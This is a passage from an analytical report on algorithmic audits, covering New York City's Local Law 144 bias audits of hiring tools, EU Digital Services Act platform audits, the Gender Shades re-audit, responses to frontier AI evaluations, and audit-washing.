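Which tools to audit was more contentious. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. The rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a résumé-scoring tool's output 40 per cent of the weight, and the interview and references 30 per cent each, therefore needs an audit. Another employer using the same tool would not need one if it gave the score and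 the interview 35 per cent each and references 30 per cent.

Civil society groups asked the department to drop this test, but it kept the test, as industry had asked. Some interviewees told Groves and colleagues that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

For tools that select candidates, the auditor has to calculate impact ratios by comparing each group's selection rate with the highest group's. For tools that score candidates, the department first proposed comparing each group's average score. It then switched to the "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Holistic AI, an auditing firm, warned in a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that some patterns of scores could make this measure misleading, but the department kept it.

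New York's rules exclude auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. One hiring platform had wanted to let companies use an internal team. Audit firms, which stood to gain the work, supported the independence requirement. But the rules don't require auditors to have any qualifications, and the employer can still choose and pay its auditor.

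### Employers that published nothing

The law relies on job-seekers finding the audits, so for *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for them. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about an automated tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

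These figures don't measure how many employers broke the law. If no audit can be found on an employer's website, the employer may not use an automated tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't substantially assist anyone. It may also be waiting for an auditor, have hidden the report deep in the site, or have chosen to keep a bad result private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can confirm that some employers comply but can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law or aren't covered by it.

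The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses, where automated screening may be more or less common.

Employers have a good reason to keep bad results private. A rejected applicant could use a published ratio below 0.8 in a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than the city's fines. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also describe an employer that removed a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it might have done so because it had stopped using the tool. The published audits are therefore probably more favourable than the unpublished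 ones.

### How often the ratios fell below four-fifths

Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict this, because it found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of audits. The team spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits.

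Much of the difference comes from what each team counted. A full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of them. If each ratio had a 2.3 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, as in the earlier sample, and the chances were independent, 42 per cent of audits would have at least one low ratio. The 53 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate.

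All the low ratios involved race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern, as an auditor would expect if many of the gaps were due to small numbers.

Selecting one more person can noticeably change the impact ratio of a small group. In the city's own example, a made-up audit of 2,571 applicants whose sex and race are known, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

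To deal with small groups, the rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, object that this removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, among others, from the audits meant to protect them. Both work for the auditing company Eticas, but the evidence supports them. In the reports that Wright and colleagues read, auditors had left out 20 per cent of the ratios for this reason, and most of those were for Indigenous groups.

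A percentage is also the wrong way to decide whether a group is too small, and a minimum number of people would work better. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 19,000, which is easily large enough to measure. In another of the city's made-up audits, four Pacific Islander men are 2.4 per cent of 168 applicants, so the auditor has to include them. Three of the four score above the median, which ties the group for the highest rate. If the fourth had too, the group would have become the comparison group, and nearly every other group's ratio would have fallen by about a quarter.

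### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave these applicants out of the calculations. Gerchick and colleagues found that this information was missing for some applicants in 83 per cent of the audits. In several audits, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if every unknown applicant belonged to it:

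Lowest rate = known members selected ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

Highest rate = (known members selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and there are 30 more applicants whose sex nobody recorded. The published ratio is 0.80. If all 30 are women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate is 40/130, or 0.31. If it advanced them all, the rate is 70/130, or 0.54. The table compares these rates with the men's rate of 0.5, and adds the case in which half of the unknown applicants are women:

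| Unknown applicants who are women | Lowest rate for women | Highest rate for women | Range of the impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40/100 | 40/100 | 0.80 |
| 15 of 30 | 40/115 | 55/115 | 0.70 to 0.96 |
| All 30 | 40/130 | 70/130 | 0.62 to 1.08 |

When the researchers assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, 70 per cent of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8. This assumption is deliberately extreme and can't be true of every group at once. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

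Both figures show how many of the published ratios are too uncertain to rule out a failure of the four-fifths rule, not how many tools fail it. The milder assumption may be too generous, because people who expect discrimination might be less willing to state their race. The calculation also keeps the men's rate fixed, although some of the unknown applicants could be men. Letting both rates vary widens the range in the example slightly, to between 0.61 and 1.10.

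Employers and auditors often ignored this uncertainty. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### The data behind the ratios

The rules normally require data from real use of the tool. An auditor may use test data only if there isn't enough real data for a statistically significant audit, and the summary must explain why. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. In a large enough sample, random scores produce ratios close to 1 whatever the tool does, so such an audit can't detect bias. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

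Audits that use real data can mislead too. Several employers may share one audit that pools their data, though any employer that has already used the tool must contribute its own. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on tools from HireVue, appeared to share some of the same results. This may well be legal, but a JetBlue applicant can't tell how many of the people in the report applied to JetBlue. The rules also don't require the data to be recent or to come from New York.

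Auditors told Groves and colleagues that getting good data was one of their hardest tasks. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the data and may refuse to share it. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Another had a client that kept no record of applicants' sex and assumed half were women because about half of Americans are. Some auditors inferred race and sex from names, which Groves and colleagues say the rules prohibit. One auditor pointed out that a dishonest auditor could easily pick the rows of data that gave the best results.

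### Scores above the median

The scoring rate is accurate only for an employer that advances the top half of its applicants. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly inaccurate it can be for other employers. Two groups could both have scores that average 50 and follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 5 for Group A and 15 for Group B. Half of each group would score above the median, so the impact ratio would be a perfect 1.0.

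If the employer interviews only people who score above 60, however, about 2 per cent of Group A and 25 per cent of Group B get an interview, a ratio of 0.09. If it instead rejects only people who score below 40, Group B does worse, with a ratio of 0.76. The department's first measure, the average score, would also have missed both gaps.

Filippi and colleagues, who work for Holistic AI, then tested the measure on real scores for 77,460 candidates. A recruitment company had trained ten models and advanced candidates who scored above 50 out of 100. The researchers checked each model for gaps by sex and by ethnicity, which gave 20 comparisons. In three of them, the company's cut-off produced a ratio below 0.8 for at least one group, but the median did not. This failure rate is fairly modest, but the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, and the median could be a much worse guide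 for an employer that interviews only the top 5 per cent.

The researchers suggest averaging the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. Without information about which cut-offs employers use, both measures give cut-offs that no employer would use the same weight as realistic ones. A simpler solution is to calculate the ratio at the employer's own cut-off. When several employers share an audit, the auditor could publish the ratios at a range of cut-offs, so that each employer and its applicants can look up the relevant one.

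### Weak enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline, and 75 per cent of them never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that, in one case, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

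DCWP reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the quality of the audits and the auditors' independence. Neither review could have caught employers that published nothing, because DCWP had taken the 32 names from researchers' lists of companies with published audits.

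In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the previous administration had given it no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also said that it had not received many complaints. The Comptroller's test calls suggest one reason for this. Another is that applicants can't complain about a tool they never find out about.

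The department told the Comptroller that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to train staff, track complaints, check that employers renew their audits each year, and make more use of the city's technology office. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also refused to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found, though it might review some of them. These refusals matter more than the promises, because the city can't resolve null compliance without its own investigations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account agrees with theirs on the main findings.

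The city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. The Illinois Human Rights Act is more direct. Since 1 January 2026 it has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

### Public data and a new profession

One auditor defended Local Law 144 to Groves and colleagues as "the first pancake", which always turns out badly but has to come before the better ones. Supporters can credit the law with producing public data about hiring tools and creating a market for people who audit them.

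The public data have been useful mainly for judging the audits. Gerchick and colleagues could work out the effect of missing information only because the final rules made auditors disclose how many applicants they had left out, a requirement that DCWP added after public comments. Researchers also discovered the random test data because the audit had to be published. But the city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers or auditors replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. A public register with permanent copies would be an inexpensive improvement, and requiring registration before a tool is used would make missing audits much easier to spot.

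The law created a market for audits, but the claim that it created a profession is weaker. A profession would also need shared standards and a way to exclude people who break them. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 organisations that carried out the audits, but the people Groves and colleagues interviewed didn't agree on what an auditor is. Some only measured bias, some also advised clients on how to reduce it, and others certified that somebody else had done an audit properly. A few rejected the title of auditor, partly because they wanted to sell advice, which paid better. For some early audits, employers used another department of their own organisation, which they considered independent.

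Some interviewees thought the audits had done good inside companies. One auditor said clients who got bad results went through something like the stages of grief, first denying that they had sent the right data and eventually accepting the results. Another said the audits got staff talking about how their employer used AI. These accounts are plausible, but they come from people who sell audits. Even when a company accepts its results, the law doesn't require it to change anything.

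Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. The published ratios can't show a trend, because employers decide whether they are covered and may withhold bad results. The ratios also can't show whether the tools are fairer than the recruiters they assist, because employers don't have to publish the same figures for human decisions. The company that stopped using automated tools for its New York jobs no longer needs an audit, which might have helped show whether the change made its hiring there more or less fair.

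## Judging an audit's quality and its effects

Researchers could tell that some of New York's bias audits were badly done, even though nobody can say whether the audits made hiring fairer. An audit's quality doesn't determine its effect, because a careful audit can change nothing and a company may fix its product out of embarrassment over a careless one. Anyone judging whether an audit was sound should therefore look at how the auditor worked, and judge its effect by comparing what the company did afterwards with what it would probably have done anyway.

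### Six checks

| Check | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The measure fits the harm | A written definition, and a comparison with a second measure | The auditor used the company's own definition without questioning it |
| The sample is large enough | The number of cases in each group, and the smallest gap the test could detect | Percentages without counts |
| The access supports the claim | A list of what the auditor saw, and which version of the system she tested | A claim about a whole model based on a few outputs |
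| The auditor is independent | Who paid her, who set the scope, who could edit the report, and what else she sells to the company | Secret contract terms |
| The report admits what it left out | Every group, system or rule the auditor skipped, with the reason | Totals that cover only what she assessed |
| Someone else could repeat the work | Prompts, code and data, or a copy of them held by a regulator | "We inspected a sample" |

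These checks shouldn't be added up into a score, because a strength in one can't make up for a failure in another. An auditor who compared the health algorithm's predicted costs with actual costs would have missed the bias, even with records of nearly 50,000 patients.

Independence can be especially hard to check from a company's own documents. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. The developers ran 68 per cent of the evaluations themselves and funded some of the outside evaluators.

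### Reporting formats without a settled standard

A standard form can make these checks easier. *Audit Cards* proposes one with six headings: who the auditors are, what they examined, how they tested it, what access they had, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. Most of the reports it examined left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the auditors' level of access.

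Other formats cover a single kind of test. STREAM, for example, is for reports on whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to check what three developers' reports from spring 2025 included and omitted. A format this narrow can require exact details of a test, but it wouldn't suit an audit of a hiring tool.

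*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much evaluators working inside an AI company should publish. They could publish nothing, disclose only that a review took place, or publish findings with limits on what the company can remove. They could also publish any unresolved disagreements with the company. Disclosing only that a review took place seems the worst option for the public, because the company gets credit for being reviewed but nobody outside learns the result.

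None of these formats determines how good an audit has to be. There is no agreed standard for AI auditors, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) still described standards as emerging. Auditors often borrow the general assurance standard ISAE 3000, but it doesn't specify how many dieting videos a platform may show a teenager before the platform should fail the audit.

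### The first audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms and search engines to hire an auditor each year. The auditor can't have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to what Panigutti and colleagues call meaningful access to the company's algorithms and IT systems, including testing environments. The auditor then gives an opinion on the company's compliance with each obligation, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative, and the company has to publish the report.

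Nineteen services published their first reports in late 2024. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, notes that three large accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the audits. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. The table shows results for four services from Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, with totals calculated from her figures for all 19:

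| Service (auditor) | Compliant | Partly compliant | Not compliant | No verdict because of an EU investigation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (Holistic AI) | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facebook (EY) | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| X (FTI) | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Booking.com (Deloitte) | 33 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 30 |
| All 19 services | 1,063 | 93 | 39 | 53 | 57 |

According to Compact's *From regulation to reality*, about 81 per cent of these results are favourable, yet 18 of the 19 services received a negative overall opinion. A few shortcomings are enough to make the overall opinion negative. Google Shopping, for example, complied with 62 obligations and partly complied with the other two. The overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how well a platform did.

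The auditors did find faults. For example, EY reported that Facebook and Instagram had not published required information about when they stop users from earning money. But Zornetta found that most auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own documents and processes. Few systematically compared a platform's transparency reports with its entries in the EU's public database of moderation decisions, although this could have exposed inconsistencies.

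Many of the audits also fail the first check, which is whether the measure fits the harm. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, points out that EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law. EY copied the legal text and, where it could, added Meta's definition of terms such as "timely". Platforms must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users on that feed once they had chosen it, but EY's reports did not raise the problem.

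The auditors also declined to use much of the access the law gave them. EY said in its YouTube audit that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's of LinkedIn contained similar statements. These auditors could still say whether a platform had documented its assessment of the risks from its recommendations, but not whether the recommendations were safe.

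On the fifth check, the auditors disclosed what they had skipped, but their reason was weak. EY gave no verdict on 14 of Facebook's obligations because the European Commission was investigating them and might have evidence EY had not seen. An industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong had advised auditors to withhold a verdict in many such cases. Albert suspects the auditors feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them. An auditor could instead report her findings and say that the Commission might know more. Holznagel sees no legal basis for skipping the obligations, which are also the ones where an independent opinion would be most useful.

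FTI did give opinions on X's obligations under investigation, including negative ones on how X assessed and reduced risks to society. But it also found that X gave researchers proper access to public data, which contradicted the Commission's preliminary findings and its later decision to fine X.

### What changed in later rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared 23 reports from the second round of audits with 19 from the first. Negative opinions on individual obligations fell from 11 to 6 per cent, and positive opinions without comments rose from 72 to 79 per cent. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the system works.

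KPMG's percentages also appear to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Its first-round figures match Zornetta's if those obligations are excluded and "partly compliant" counts as negative. Leaving them out makes a large difference for some platforms. EY found Facebook compliant with 47 obligations in the first round, which is 90 per cent of the 52 it judged but only 71 per cent of the 66 that applied.

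X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on managing risks to society, then replaced FTI with BDO, which belongs to the same industry group as the three large firms. BDO gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating, and no negative opinion on any individual obligation. Among the original 19, only AliExpress also changed auditors. The two companies had only 28 of the 132 shortcomings in the first round, so new auditors can't explain why the rate of negative opinions nearly halved. Platforms may have improved their conduct, their paperwork or both.

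Wikipedia went from a perfect record to the highest share of negative opinions, although it kept the same auditor. Part of the change may come from how KPMG counted opinions. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion on each article of the law, and KPMG counted it once for every obligation in that article. KPMG also reports that negative opinions on recommender systems disappeared in the second round. This is weak evidence that those systems became safer, because auditors had been willing to offer little assurance about algorithms.

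*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the third round of reports on 1 December, when companies were still publishing them. Most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, which gives auditors a firmer standard. The auditor FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub still refuses to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument, but auditors can't make companies change. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to its list of very large services in August 2026, so more companies will soon face these audits.

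Liberties, a European civil liberties group, compared platforms' own risk reports from 2024 and 2025 and found no meaningful change in how the platforms described and addressed threats to elections and public debate.

### Gender Shades and its re-audit

It is hard to show that an audit caused a change, because the company may have made it anyway. The 2019 follow-up to Gender Shades dealt with this problem better than most studies.

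The original study, published in 2018, used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru chose politicians because their photographs and genders were public, and chose the countries to get a wide range of skin tones. They sent the results to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ before publication and named all three in the paper.

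In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies' products again on the same photographs, and added products from two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives error rates in per cent, with the original rate before the arrow:

| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
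|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8 → 1.5 | 6.0 → 0.3 | 1.7 → 0.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5 → 4.1 | 0.7 → 1.3 | 6.0 → 1.0 | 0.8 → 0.5 |
| IBM (named) | 34.7 → 17.0 | 12.0 → 0.6 | 7.1 → 2.4 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Amazon (not named) | 31.4 in 2018 | 1.3 in 2018 | 7.1 in 2018 | 0.0 in 2018 |
| Kairos (not named) | 22.5 in 2018 | 1.3 in 2018 | 6.4 in 2018 | 0.0 in 2018 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months and improved most for darker-skinned women, the group for which they had done worst. IBM still misclassified about one in six of these women, but Amazon and Kairos did worse. These rates are too old to show how current products perform.

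A single audit could have shown only that the products were biased in 2017. Testing them again showed that they had improved, but face-classification software might have been improving everywhere. The study is stronger evidence of the audit's effect because it also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. If the whole industry had been fixing this problem at the same pace, these two companies should have had lower error rates by August 2018.

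The comparison would be better still if the researchers had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 10 percentage points over the period without any publicity, only about 9 points of Microsoft's roughly 19-point drop could be credited to the audit. Amazon and Kairos may also have started further behind. Five companies are a small sample, and nobody chose at random which ones to name.

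The named companies may also have tuned their products to pass this particular test. New photographs would help to check this, but an auditor should also keep some of the old ones to compare results over time. Still, the largest gains at all three companies were in the group the audit had highlighted, so the audit probably caused much of the improvement.

### Whether AI companies respond to outside evaluations

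The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) asked a similar question about the most capable AI models. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse to an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of companies' own safety policies.

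Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those (86 per cent), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company had to link it publicly to the evaluation. The researchers found that governments had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in policy, and only one case involved binding action.

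The 86 per cent figure may include risks that companies addressed, because a company that quietly fixed a problem would count as not responding, and so would one that announced a fix without crediting the evaluator. Companies have reasons to do either, since a public explanation could help attackers or invite a lawsuit. But the 25 documented responses may not all have worked. The study is good evidence that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company acted, which is itself a failure of accountability.

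Evaluators could learn more by copying the Gender Shades re-audit. If an evaluator found that a chatbot gave dangerous instructions when given a certain kind of prompt, she could repeat the test on the next version, whatever the company had announced. She could also test models from companies the first report didn't name. If only the named company's model improved, that would suggest the report had an effect, while an improvement in all of them might reflect general progress.

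### Audit-washing

Critics argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because its false assurance can excuse the harm it was supposed to prevent. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* gives the example of Google, which submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against it during the same period in cases suggesting that it had broken wiretapping law. Such assessments compare a company with its own goals. EY similarly judged Facebook by Meta's definitions.

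The German Marshall Fund also discusses the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018, but this is a less convincing example. The auditors' final report, in 2020, was highly critical and called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook promised to adopt more of the recommendations, but not all of them. That was a failure to act on an audit, but such a damning report seems unlikely to have falsely reassured anyone.

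Weak audits are well documented, including the New York audits based on random scores, but there is less evidence that they mislead people. Civil rights groups were sceptical of Facebook's audit from the start, and researchers quickly criticised the first Article 37 reports. These critics are experts, though, and a job applicant or a busy official may be easier to reassure. Researchers could test this by showing people the same product with a weak audit, a thorough audit or no audit, and asking how much they trust it.

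Defenders of limited audits reply that these audits create records others can use. Albert criticises the platform audits but accepts that they give some basic visibility into what companies do. Holznagel learned from EY's report that Facebook allows itself 72 hours to deal with a complaint "without undue delay", and that it blocks users for 24 hours once they have broken the rules seven times in a year. He considers the seven-violation threshold surprisingly lenient. A regulator or campaigner can now challenge both policies. Because X changed auditors, anyone can also compare BDO's report with FTI's.

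This defence works only when the record is public and includes the unfavourable parts, and some New York employers kept their reports secret. Even a public record can achieve little by itself. X published FTI's criticisms and then declined to act on FTI's recommendations.
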